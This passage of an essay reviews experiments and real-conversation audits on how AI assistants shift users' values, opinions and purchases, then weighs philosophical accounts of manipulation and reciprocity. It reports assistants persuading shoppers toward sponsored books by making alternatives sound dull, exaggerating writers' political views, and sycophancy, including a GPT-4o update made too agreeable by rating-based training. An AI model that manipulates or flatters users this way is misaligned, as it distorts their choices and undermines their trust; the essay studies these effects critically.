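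After the conversations, personal focus had risen more than in the control group, by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. These effects (*d* between 0.37 and 0.51) are about twice the shift in opinions that Jakesch and colleagues found with a deliberately biased model, though the two studies measured different things. Almost all of the increase came from self-enhancement, as people rated ambition higher but did not report caring much less about others. By the next dilemma, which participants tackled without AI, the difference from the control group had almost disappeared.

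A shift that fades within the hour can still matter if someone makes a decision in the meantime. The man might accept the job that evening. But Rahman and colleagues did not score which course of action people recommended, so nobody knows whether the shift changed their advice. The conversations also took a few minutes longer than the reading and made people think harder, so a talk with a friend might have had the same effect. The researchers connect the result with the Western lean that audits find in these models, but they did not test that explanation.

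Participants rated all three assistants favourably, and their ratings did not predict whose values had changed. However, the researchers did not directly ask participants whether they had noticed a change in themselves.

An assistant can also change how a person comes across to others. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to rate their agreement with political proposals, list their reasons and write a paragraph giving their opinion. An AI model then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph. Participants could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they did so only 23% of the time. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI paragraph to their own for explaining their opinion to someone, and in about half of those they said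 it expressed their opinion better.

More than 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. With AI help, the same writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, 7.8 points more confident, less angry and more educated. Nobody had told the models to exaggerate, and some had been asked to improve or rewrite the writer's full paragraph. When the researchers described such changes, writers welcomed some and objected to others, with an average tolerance of 81 for AI making their writing clearer and 35 for AI making their political views look more extreme.

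This influence also reaches people who never used the assistant. In a follow-up with almost 8,000 new readers, AI-assisted paragraphs were somewhat more persuasive than the writers' own, and the whole advantage came from paragraphs in which the AI had greatly changed how the writer came across. The experiment covered only British political opinions, and people might edit more carefully if their job depended on the text. But a reader persuaded by such a paragraph will naturally credit the writer and has no reason to think about the company that trained the model.

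### Labels, warnings and debriefing

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and her colleagues tested whether warning people about the assistant's bias would reduce its influence. They warned some participants before the writing task and others straight afterwards, but neither group shifted any less than the people who got no warning. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying that "nothing helped". The team had expected the warnings to work because similar ones had helped people resist misinformation.

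Williams-Ceci wondered whether people need the warning right next to the biased text. The shopping experiment combined an advance warning with labels beside the sponsored books, and 55.5% of participants still chose a sponsored book. The 5.7-point difference from the unlabelled assistant was not statistically significant. This doesn't show that labels are useless, because the margins of error also allow for a true drop of as much as twelve points. The comparison is also a little less secure because the group with labels took part a few weeks after the group without them.

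Labels doubled detection accuracy, but only to 35.1%, which is surprisingly low given that the answer was on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels without connecting them to the assistant's advice. A shopper can learn from a label who paid, but not that the assistant deliberately made the other books sound dull, which was a large part of the persuasion.

Röttger and colleagues tried pop-up notices with a further 669 writers. Some notices said that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, which earlier writers had objected to. People edited no more than before, and their preference for the AI text was no weaker. The researchers conclude that ignorance is unlikely to be the reason people accept it. That conclusion seems premature, because a writer who knows that AI tends to exaggerate still can't see how strangers will read a particular paragraph.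 Ruling out ignorance would require showing writers the ratings of their own two versions and then letting them choose.

Full disclosure afterwards had a little more effect. When Salvi and colleagues explained the experiment and named the sponsored books, participants could again choose between the book and the dollar. In the three persuasion conditions, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points. Only about a third had kept it at first, so the net loss was roughly one in seven of them. The drop was just as large among people who had seen labels all along, so they must have learned something from the explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels. Most of those who had kept their book still wanted it. This doesn't necessarily mean they failed to resist persuasion, because a person can learn that an assistant pushed a novel and still look forward to reading it.

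These experiments suggest that warnings don't reliably protect people's opinions or choices. Warnings may still be worth having, because people can't complain about influence they don't know about. A shopper who knows that a company paid for a recommendation can complain about the practice even if the recommendation worked on her.

### How long the influence lasts

Most of these effects were measured within minutes, but Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested for effects after two weeks. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral subjects. The persuading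 chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

Ratings above the midpoint fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and were 6.8 two weeks later, among the 47 people who came back. Low ratings, which only 26 of them had given, rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings of the cases in the neutral condition barely changed. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but it is safer to say that it lasted, because the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant.

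The first rating decided the direction of persuasion, so the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle. This is a problem because people who give an extreme answer one day tend to give a more moderate one the next time, even without a chatbot. Comparing averages with the neutral cases does not fully rule out this explanation, because high ratings drifting down and low ones drifting up could cancel out in the neutral average. Teng and colleagues report further checks that exclude it, but the study had few participants, and a larger one that chose the direction at random would be more convincing.

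They also conclude that participants were unaware of the persuasion, on the grounds that people found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. But people can like someone they know is trying to persuade them. The autocomplete and shopping experiments asked about bias directly, so they are better evidence of whether people notice it.

One conversation with Teng's chatbot affected participants for two weeks, while the shift Rahman and colleagues measured disappeared almost at once. Two differences between the studies could explain this. Teng's chatbot argued for a conclusion, and participants later rated the same cases, so they may have remembered an argument about that manager and his relative. Rahman's participants moved on to a new dilemma and rated new portraits. A changed judgment about one case can probably outlast a temporary change in what feels important.

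Neither study followed people who use an assistant every day, so it is unclear whether repeated small shifts add up or people come to discount the assistant's slant. Even if the effect always wore off within an hour, someone who consults an assistant before every difficult decision would make most of those decisions under its influence.

### Real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that took place outside experiments, between users and Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. They used software that analyses conversations without showing researchers the raw text, partly to look for conversations that could distort a user's value judgments. They count a value judgment as distorted if it is "inauthentic", meaning that it doesn't fit the deeper principles the person normally lives by.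 Their example is someone who cares about a forest but comes to believe that economic needs should override protecting it, because an assistant has pressured them without their noticing.

The researchers could rarely tell a person's deeper principles from a transcript, so they counted cases where users handed moral judgments over to the assistant, which were easier to see. In some conversations, the assistant declared a partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship without asking what the user cared about. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort someone's beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, and severe potential to distort value judgments was rarer still. The rates were substantially higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, which would include the case of the man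 with the job offer.

His conversation would probably not count, because he asked for advice and did not ask the assistant to decide what was right. The study can find people who rely heavily on an assistant, but a slight tilt in otherwise reasonable advice would leave nothing unusual in the transcript. The low rates are therefore reassuring about extreme dependence but are little evidence about the kind of shift that Rahman and colleagues found. The researchers did see signs of actual harm in a few conversations. In some of these, users sent messages the assistant had written and later regretted it, one of them saying "it wasn't me", so they noticed the influence only after they had acted on it.

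### Why approval hides the problem

Developers learn what users think largely from their ratings, which were misleading in these studies. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Participants in the study by Röttger and colleagues disliked the idea of AI exaggerating their politics but then chose the text that did so. Training an assistant on such choices may strengthen tendencies that the same users would reject if asked directly.

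Reducing the exaggeration can also lose a developer some goodwill. Röttger and colleagues had a model write several versions of each paragraph, then used software trained on readers' ratings to select the version closest to the writer's own stance. This cut the exaggeration by 55%, but it also made the writing seem less clear and confident, and the share of cases in which people preferred the AI text to their own fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. Simply instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce the exaggeration. A company could cite these figures as evidence that it gives people what they want. Users could reply that they wanted clear writing and never asked to sound more extreme, but the company would learn this only if it asked about the two separately.

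Someone who suspects an influence may still be unable to confirm it. In the experiment on social media, the favourable suggestions changed the answers of about ten in every hundred people. The researchers could not tell which ten, and neither could the ten themselves, because many others gave the same answer without any influence. If one of them wanted to complain, her own experience would not be enough, and she would need evidence of how the assistant affects users in general.

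## Concealed influence compared with the open influence of a culture

Suppose someone used that evidence to show that an assistant makes its users put their careers first. The developer could reply that parents, schools, religions and newspapers have always influenced people's priorities. Children don't consent to being taught their parents' view of work, and by the time they are old enough to object, their parents have already influenced how they judge it. If a family may pass on ambition to its children, it is hard to see what is wrong with an assistant instilling it in adults, who can close the app.

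The developer is right that nobody's values are free of outside influence. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research from psychology, economics and sociology and concludes that people form their preferences through experience, tools and contact with others. Many institutions also shape preferences on purpose. Schools teach tolerance and public health campaigns try to make smoking less attractive, and people generally accept both.

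An assistant could hardly avoid influencing people. Kanwal and Tran discuss a criterion from Carroll and colleagues, under which a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person might come to hold. The man with the job offer might end up caring most about his career or most about his relationship. Advice fails the criterion if it would leave him worse off than no advice would, judged by either set of preferences. Doing nothing always passes, so the assistant would often have to stay silent.

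An ordinary upbringing also influences people without their consent, so a critic of the assistant's influence has to find a further fault that an upbringing doesn't share. Philosophers have proposed several tests that might identify one, mostly without AI assistants in mind.

### Hidden influence and influence nobody would admit to

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, which the person does not notice and could not easily detect by trying. Persuasion is open, and so is coercion, since someone with a gun to his head knows why he is obeying. A manipulated person acts on someone else's reasons while believing they are his own.

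An influence can be open even if the people it affects don't understand the psychology behind it. A smoker who sees a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet knows roughly who put it there and why, even if she has never read a study on disgust. If she learned that the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the pictures to turn smokers into drinkers, she would rightly feel manipulated. Manipulation in this sense is narrower than concealed influence, because the hiding has to be deliberate. People expect much of life to affect them in ways they don't notice, but they don't expect someone to be secretly interfering.

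In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls required that everyone in a just society be able to know the principles that govern it. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein adapted this requirement into a publicity test in *Nudge* (2008), their book on steering people's choices without restricting them. They argued that a government should not adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its own citizens. They opposed subliminal messages even if the government announced them in advance, because people still couldn't notice the messages influencing them.

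A careers adviser could tell every client that she pushes people towards ambition because she has seen too many regret their caution. She would pass the publicity test, and her clients could argue with her. An employer that runs a career-advice app and secretly instructs it to encourage long hours would probably not want to tell users about that instruction.

An influence can pass the publicity test and still go unnoticed by the people it affects. A school may tell anyone who asks that its prize-givings are meant to make pupils competitive, while the eight-year-olds on the stage don't know this.

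### Whether the person would accept how the value arose

John Christman's test concerns how a person came to hold a value. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele 2020) quotes the original version, in which a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she paid attention to its development and did not resist it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational. In later work, Christman asked whether she would feel alienated from the value once she knew how she had acquired it.

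A lawyer might learn in her thirties that her parents deliberately praised her only for exam results. If she thinks this was fair enough and carries on, her ambition is her own by Christman's standard. But she may feel that the ambition is really her parents'. Christman doesn't require that she be able to give it up. According to a review of his book *The Politics of Persons*, he accepts that some commitments define people so completely that it would be unrealistic to require the ability to reject them.

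This comes closer than hiddenness to explaining why an ordinary upbringing is usually acceptable and a cruel one isn't. But in *Autonomy, Self Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman considers the problem that his view seems to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. The problem is greater with an assistant, because the man with the job offer has no access to the training text or the raters' preferences, while the lawyer was present throughout her childhood and can ask her mother about it.

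Christman's test also has a circularity that many others share. If a conversation has made the man more ambitious, he will already have that greater ambition when he judges the conversation, and he may well be grateful for it. The lawyer likewise judges her parents by standards they shaped.

### Whether the influence shows people reasons

Sunstein has also proposed his own test, under which an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to a person's capacity for reflection. The philosopher Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, finds this too broad, because plenty of harmless influence doesn't engage anyone's reflection. He also rejects the idea that manipulation must be hidden. In one of his examples, taken from Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes.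 She sees clearly what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels. In another, Zaire, who works in online marketing, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She had not planned to have children and knows why she is seeing the advertisements, but she starts to have doubts.

Klenk points out that, under the hiddenness test, a salesman has not manipulated a customer who sees through his trick, so whether he manipulates people depends, oddly, on how alert they are. Klenk adds that policymakers who accept this view may be tempted to educate the public and leave the manipulators alone. The autocomplete experiments give this worry some practical support, since warning people about the bias did not protect them from it.

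Klenk proposes instead that manipulation is careless influence. An influencer M manipulates a person S if

1. M aims for S to do, think or feel something by means of some method, and
2. M disregards whether the method reveals to S any reasons S may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The second condition is about why M chose the method. A friend who wants the man to take the job might describe the work in detail so that he can see what is good about it. Another friend might say whatever seems most likely to persuade him. Even if that happens to be a sound argument, the second friend is still manipulating him, because she would have used an unsound one if it had seemed more likely to work.

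By this definition, parents manipulate their children all the time. They may care whether a child has good reasons to do her homework, but they use whatever gets it done, because she can't yet grasp those reasons. Klenk accepts this result. He uses "manipulation" as a morally neutral term and suspects that manipulating young children is often permissible. In *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019), he and a co-author also argue that a manipulated person can remain fully autonomous, so researchers who claim a loss of autonomy need evidence for it.

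The definition only identifies a kind of influence, so a critic still has to show what is wrong with it in a given case. One possible answer is that the parents' excuse no longer applies once a child can understand reasons and demand them. A sixteen-year-old can do both, as can nearly everyone who asks an assistant for career advice.

### Whether the source contains its own critics

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre described a living tradition as a "historically extended, socially embodied argument", partly about the tradition's own purposes. A university stays alive in this sense as long as its members dispute what it is for. Seyla Benhabib argued in *The Claims of Culture* (2002) that cultures look unified mainly from outside, and that the people living in them tell conflicting stories about what they share.

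A family that prizes careers may include a grandfather who regrets the evenings he missed and an aunt who left a law firm to look after her children. A child in that family learns their objections along with the value. She doesn't need a theory of influence to disagree with the value, because she has heard people she trusts disagree with it.

An assistant has also learned from the writings of grandfathers and aunts, and can argue well against ambition on request. But an aunt's arguments may change what her family teaches the next child, while an assistant's criticism of its own advice normally has no effect on what it tells the next user.

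### One value from three sources

The table applies these tests to one value, that career comes before family. The parents praise achievement and talk about work at dinner. The newspaper runs admiring profiles of people who moved cities for a promotion. The assistant's advice favours career, as it might with the job offer, and nobody at the developer planned this.

| Test | Family | Newspaper | AI assistant |
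|---|---|---|---|
| Could the person easily find out what is influencing them? | Usually, though praise and habit can work unnoticed | Mostly, though readers don't see the stories the editor left out | Rarely, because a user sees one answer and no alternatives |
| Could the influencer defend the method openly? | Yes for encouragement; no for coldness after a bad exam | Yes for an editorial line; no for a paid profile presented as journalism | Yes for the training method; no for a secret instruction to promote ambition |
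| Would the person accept how the value arose? | Depends on the person, who knows much of the history | Often, since adults choose their newspaper | Hard to tell, since the user knows almost none of the history |
| Did the influencer choose the method to show reasons? | Often not with small children, more often with adults | In an argued column, yes; in a headline written for clicks, no | Only as far as the training rewarded giving reasons |
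| Does the source contain critics who can change it? | Usually, unless the family silences them | Yes, through columnists, letters and staff | It can state objections, but they don't change its advice to others |

The tests are better at separating good influence from bad within each source than at separating one source from another. For example, a parent who turns cold after a child's bad exam does worse on the publicity test than a developer that documents its training. The assistant does worst on whether users can detect the influence and whether they would accept how it came about. In both cases users lack information, which a developer could partly supply, but publishing more would not give critics the power to change the assistant.

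The tests also disagree about particular cases. Janice's father influences her openly, so he is not manipulating her under Susser and colleagues' definition, but he is under Klenk's. Friends who worry about a woman's drinking might quietly share accurate health articles where she will see them. Because they hide their plan, this is manipulation under Susser and colleagues' definition, but not under Klenk's if they chose the articles to show her why she should drink less.

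### When nobody intended the shift

The disagreement matters most for the assistant in the table, whose lean came from the training text and the raters' tastes. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, it does not manipulate anyone, because nobody hid anything on purpose. It also passes the publicity test, but only because the developer does not know about the lean and could honestly describe everything it did without mentioning careers. Intention does not matter under Christman's test. The man might or might not feel alienated from a priority that he got from the habits of anonymous web writers.

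Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, adjusts his account for such cases by replacing intention with function. A video recommender's function is to keep people watching, and it selects an extremist video regardless of whether the viewer has any reason to watch it. On this view, the system manipulates the viewer even if no engineer intended this. Klenk now calls the fault "indifference" instead of "carelessness", because the older term suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many are cunning and thorough.

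Klenk's account, which is based on function, covers only part of the assistant's case. Training on ratings gives the assistant's answers the function of pleasing people, so an answer that flatters a user's ambition because flattery scores well would count as manipulative. However, the flattery's function is to win a good rating, and the change in the user's priorities is a side effect. A lean that came from the training text may serve no function, and an assistant trained to give careful reasons could still have it. Klenk says the account needs more work to avoid classing generative AI systems as manipulative too broadly.

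Manipulation is a poor description of an unintended lean in an assistant's answers, at least until the developer finds out about it. A developer that learns of the lean from an audit and keeps the result to itself is hiding an influence, even if the answers have not changed.

### Judging the change in the person

Kanwal and Tran's approach does not depend on what anyone intended. They treat a person's preferences as changing over time, partly in response to what an AI system does and how its designers present it. These preferences have layers, from momentary wants through practical goals to identity and lasting values. In their view, a system should pursue a person's well-being only within limits on how it may change that person.

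One limit concerns conflict between the layers:

J = Σ γᵗ · D(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε

Here θₜ is the person's preferences at time t, sₜ is the situation, and D measures how strongly the layers conflict over what to do. The factor γ, which is at most 1, can make conflicts further in the future count for less, and ε is the most total conflict the system may cause. Kanwal and Tran give an example close to the job offer, in which someone works to support a family and the work then undermines the family life it was supposed to serve. Suppose the conflict between the man's layers is 0.1 at each of ten decisions if he stays and 0.5 if he moves. With γ = 1, the total is 1 if he stays and 5 if he moves, so if ε is 2, an assistant may not steer him into the move.

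The formula has a gap, because the assistant could also lower the total by persuading the man to stop caring about his partner, which would make his layers agree perfectly. Kanwal and Tran suggest resolving such conflicts by revising the practical goal so that it serves the deeper commitment again, but a measure of disagreement alone doesn't show which of the two changed.

Kanwal and Tran's limit on regret, which they call reflective endorsement, caps how dissatisfied the person can be with the whole course of events when looking back. It uses the preferences the person has at the end, so it has the same circularity as Christman's test. An assistant could pass by making the man so ambitious that he approves of everything that happened. Kanwal and Tran note that the result depends on when the person is asked, and mention checking endorsement over a longer period instead. They also want a separate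 limit on manipulation.

No formula can entirely avoid this problem if the only judge is the person who has changed. It helps to have people around who knew him before and whose values come from elsewhere. A friend might tell him that he has started talking about his partner as an obstacle.

### What cultures hide and assistants could show

That friend may not exist, or may not dare to speak. Cultures hide much of their influence, and many punish dissent. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholarship arguing that unequal power, rather than free choice, shapes many people's preferences about work, care and obedience. A woman brought up to put her husband's career before her own might first hear "What do you want?" from an assistant. Some traditions fall short of MacIntyre's ideal of a living argument, and he thought that traditions could decay. Benhabib made freedom to leave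 the group one of her conditions for letting cultural communities run their own affairs.

An assistant also has advantages over a culture. It will argue against its own advice at any hour, without taking offence or telling people the user knows. Its developer can publish a behaviour specification, which no family has, and researchers can put the same dilemma to it thousands of times, far more often than a parent would tolerate. If developers used these possibilities fully, an assistant's values could be easier to examine than those of any upbringing.

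So far, the advantages mostly help people who are already suspicious. The man can ask for the case against moving, but he has no reason to if the answer he got looks balanced. Reading a published specification won't reveal a bias that nobody wrote into it.

Researchers who do ask may get answers that are hard to interpret. In *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025) asked GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken, to answer 72 two-option opinion questions as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India would. They then compared its answers with real survey responses from those countries. The similarity scores were higher when the model reasoned first (0.63 to 0.71) than when it gave only the number of an option (0.58 to 0.66), but the margins of error overlap in all four countries.

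A different result matters more for anyone trying to question an assistant. When the model wrote editorials, social media posts and similar texts, a grading model could not match 29% to 40% of them to either option. With bare numbers, this happened in fewer than 2% of cases. The unmatched texts may have been balanced or may have leaned in ways that a choice between two options does not capture, and a user reading one would have trouble telling which.

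### Independent sources in a culture that includes AI

A child with ambitious parents also hears from teachers, friends, novels and, later, in-laws, who may hold other views. Suppose a person hears from five sources, each with a 60% chance of favouring career over family. If the sources are independent, the chance that all five favour career is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the person has about a 92% chance of hearing at least one disagree. If the five are apps built on the same model and always favour the same side, the chance that all five favour career is 60%. Different developers' models differ, but the audits described earlier found that they tend to lean the same way, so five assistants offer less variety than five relatives.

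The relatives are becoming less independent too. The newspaper's staff may draft profiles with an AI assistant, and the parents may ask one how to motivate a teenager. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as both a generator and a gatekeeper of culture, because it produces new material and filters what reaches people. The material can be new to every human tradition. For example, experts found the Go program AlphaGo's move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol highly unconventional. People react to what AI produces, and later systems learn from their reactions.

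Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, call AI a mirror and an engine of culture, since the same models that measure what people think also help form it. They argue that the more precisely models describe a culture, the worse they become at predicting where it is going. They compare this to the uncertainty principle in physics, though the comparison is an analogy and not a measured law. It still points to a weakness in one argument a developer might use to defend its assistant, that surveys show most people do put their careers first. If millions of those people have been asking assistants for career advice, the surveys partly measure the assistants' influence.

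This would not necessarily make a culture narrower or worse. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which a few bots behaving randomly helped groups of people coordinate. Kanwal and Tran, by contrast, cite research in which access to generative AI improved individuals' creative work but made the results less diverse overall. Neither finding concerns values such as ambition, so it is still unclear how far assistants are homogenising these. But AI systems already influence the human culture they are being compared with.

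### Scale and personal tailoring

Averaging people's preferences can remove disagreement that a culture would have preserved. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) observes that developers train models on the judgments of a few thousand people and then offer the models to billions. She argues that if 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications, training will favour directness for everyone. The same would apply to advice about career and family. In a country where 60% of families put careers first, two children in five still grow up in a family that doesn't, but a single assistant that follows the majority of its raters would give every child the majority's advice.

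Gârbacea recommends training models to fit each user. People with minority values would then get advice that suits them, and the developer would impose less of a common outlook. She acknowledges that personalization could trap users in filter bubbles, lock in their values or make them easier to manipulate, but thinks developers can manage these risks by combining it with safety limits that apply to everyone.

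Lock-in would be a particular problem for the man with the job offer. If an assistant learned when he was 25 that he put his career first, it might still be advising him on that basis at 40, when an old friend would have noticed that he had changed. Tailoring also takes away the shared evidence people need to object together. All the readers of a newspaper see the same front page, and two sisters can compare what their father told them. If every user gets different advice, one person's complaint is no evidence of what anyone else received.

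Families tailor their influence too, and a mother usually knows her son's weak points better than any app. But she has only a few children to learn from, and she can't test fifty ways of phrasing her advice to see which works. An organisation with millions of users can run such tests and tailor its influence as well, which makes scale and tailoring more worrying together than either is alone.

### Private conversations and answering back

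When a father tells his son at dinner that the job matters more than the girlfriend, his wife can contradict him. If an AI assistant tells the son the same thing in private, his girlfriend can't challenge the argument because she doesn't hear it. He could show her the conversation, which would at least let her reply. But privacy protects people who couldn't safely ask the same question at home, and many people rightly value private talks with doctors or priests. Those advisers, though, belong to professions or churches whose other members know roughly what they teach.

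He can also answer back himself. If he does, the assistant will probably apologise and rewrite its advice, but his father might shout. His father may also think about the argument for a week and speak differently to the man's younger sister when her turn comes, while an objection to the assistant normally affects only that conversation.

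## Reciprocity and unequal power between users and developers

A father who considers his son's objection and changes what he tells his daughter has a reciprocal relationship with his children. They influence him, they can ask him for reasons, and he has received such advice himself. Philosophers and lawyers call all of these reciprocity, but an AI system, or the company behind it, may offer one without the others.

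### Influence in both directions

Mutual influence is the least demanding kind of reciprocity. A user's messages affect what an assistant writes next, and an assistant with a memory can adapt to that user over months. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) describes user and assistant as shaping each other. It argues that what matters psychologically is whether the user perceives a relationship, and that whether the AI "feels" it is in one is largely irrelevant. People easily perceive such a relationship. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room.

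Feeling that a relationship is mutual doesn't help someone change an assistant's values. The man with the job offer can object to the advice, but this normally changes only his own conversation, because the numbers that make up the model stay as the developer set them during training. If the app has a memory, it may save a note that applies only to him. Assistants can therefore seem to influence millions of people without any of them influencing the assistant in return.

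Users have some influence over AI systems, because developers can train later versions on their conversations and ratings. OpenAI described an example in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training an update to GPT-4o, and it concluded that this had probably helped make the model too agreeable. Few users would have asked for that change, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

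People can supply the data an AI system learns from without having a say in what it does. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, begins with two kinds of doctor from Plato's *Laws*. The slave doctor hurries from patient to patient, prescribing by trial and error without explaining or listening. The doctor who treats free citizens questions the patient and his friends, explains the illness and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees. Tasioulas compares the slave doctor to a machine learning system trained on vast amounts of data. Both doctors learn from their patients, since a remedy that makes one man worse may put the slave doctor off using it on the next, but the slave doctor's patient has no chance to say that he would rather live with the pain than take the remedy.

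Borrowers influence a bank's model through their repayment records. Someone who defaults lowers the model's estimate of how likely similar people are to repay, but he probably wouldn't consider that having a say. The bank has no repayment records for people it refused, so those with the most reason to complain have the least influence on the next model.

A rating gives a user less power than a vote gives a voter. One thumbs-down among a million ratings counts for very little, as does one vote among a million. But a voter knows what question she is answering, and officials have to count her vote and abide by the result. A developer chooses the question, decides which ratings to use and can ignore them all. It also can't tell from a thumbs-down whether the answer was too long or put too much emphasis on salary.

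### Giving way to the user

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with users or flatter them whether or not they are right. Suppose the man complains that the advice undervalues his career, and the assistant apologises and recommends moving. His partner later complains to the same app that the advice undervalues their relationship, and it apologises and recommends staying. Both feel heard, but if every objection succeeds, neither learns whether theirs was any good. A reciprocal adviser would sometimes disagree and give a reason they could challenge.

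An assistant that never gave way would be no better. Its response should depend on the quality of the objection, which a researcher could test by making good and bad objections in the same confident tone. An assistant that changed its advice after 80% of each kind would be responding to pressure, while one that did so after 80% of the good objections and 20% of the bad ones would be responding at least partly to reasons.

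Sycophancy may also protect the developer from complaints, because users who think they have won the argument have no reason to write to the company.

### Terms both sides could accept

In *Political Liberalism* (1993) and later essays, John Rawls gave reciprocity a more demanding meaning. Citizens who use political power over each other should offer terms they reasonably think the others could accept as free and equal people. Rainer Forst's *The Right to Justification* (2012) turned a similar idea into a basic right. People subject to a rule can demand reasons that hold for everyone, and those who make the rule may not claim for themselves what they deny to others or assume that others share their values.

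A bank expects a loan applicant to disclose her income and debts but keeps its approval threshold secret, so it claims a privacy it doesn't allow her. The bank could justify this by saying that people would exploit a published rule and honest borrowers would pay for the extra defaults. She might accept that reason, because she would be one of those borrowers. She has much less reason to accept the secrecy if it only saves the bank from having to argue with applicants.

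Software can draft such a justification, but the bank sets the terms and has to defend them. It matters little if only the institution satisfies this kind of reciprocity, as long as it asks people. Without speaking to any applicants, a well-meaning executive might conclude that any reasonable applicant would accept 0.90. Forst's version guards against this by letting real people demand reasons and reject bad ones.

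It is less clear that Rawls's version applies to banks and apps, because he meant it for fundamental political questions. A critic would have to show that a lender or developer has power of a similar kind.

### Judging and being judged

Jurors live under the same law as the defendant and could one day face a jury themselves. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson call this role-reversibility in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that it brings a feeling of "there but for the grace of god" to judging and makes judgment a form of self-rule. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), they add that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. Tasioulas points out that Kant, Bentham and Hegel were all sceptical about mercy in the courtroom, so not everyone would count its absence as a loss.

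*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) replies that role-reversibility is valuable because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in other ways. If the aim is to prevent callous sentences, for example, officials could test whether a system gives them before using it. This is a good reply to worries about harshness, which people can measure, but it is less convincing about self-rule, because even a system that passed this test would never be subject to its own verdicts.

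An institution can apply its rules to its own people, but this may achieve little, because it helps them notice a problem only if the problem causes them trouble too. The bank's directors may face the same threshold as everyone else when they want a loan, but on a director's salary they are unlikely to score 0.86. A developer's staff presumably use their own assistant and get the same career advice as other users, but if many of them moved to another city for their jobs, they may see nothing wrong with that advice.

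### Answering for a decision

In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Stephen Darwall considers someone standing on your foot. You could point out that pain is bad and that he can stop it, or you could demand that he get off because it is your foot. In making the demand, you assume that you have the authority to make it, and that he can recognise this authority and hold himself to it.

Tasioulas finds a similar relationship in court. A human judge commits herself to the law, to applying it as announced, and to her decision in the case, so the loser can hold her answerable. He thinks this is valuable even to someone who is sure the ruling was wrong. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who prefers an algorithm herself but reports that the offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge, even though they know a human might make more errors.

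According to Tasioulas, AI systems cannot be answerable because they cannot make commitments. Current assistants complicate this claim, since they can give the arguments for and against a commitment and then say they are making it. But if an assistant promises a user that it will take relationships more seriously, the user can't hold it to that promise in other people's conversations, and only the developer could make sure the promise is kept.

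The institution could answer for an AI system's decisions instead, since people choose the data, the model and where to use it, so someone is always responsible. Tasioulas accepts this but calls such responsibility "distal". Designers have a diffuse responsibility to everyone the system affects, while a judge answers directly to the person in front of her.

When a single case contains a mistake, it is a real loss if no one who deals with the applicant stands behind the decision. But if the dispute is about values, someone further from the case may be more useful. A loan officer who personally stands behind a refusal still can't lower the approval threshold, and may not know why the bank set it so high. The executive who approved the threshold can explain and change it, so the applicant needs access to that executive, who at present probably answers only to the board.

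### What a rule-maker owes

Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that a government that expects people to follow its rules must give them rules they can follow. The rules must be general, public, clear and reasonably stable. They must not apply to past actions, contradict one another or demand the impossible, and officials must follow them too. This is a kind of reciprocity because citizens plan their lives around the announced rules and officials, in return, apply only those rules.

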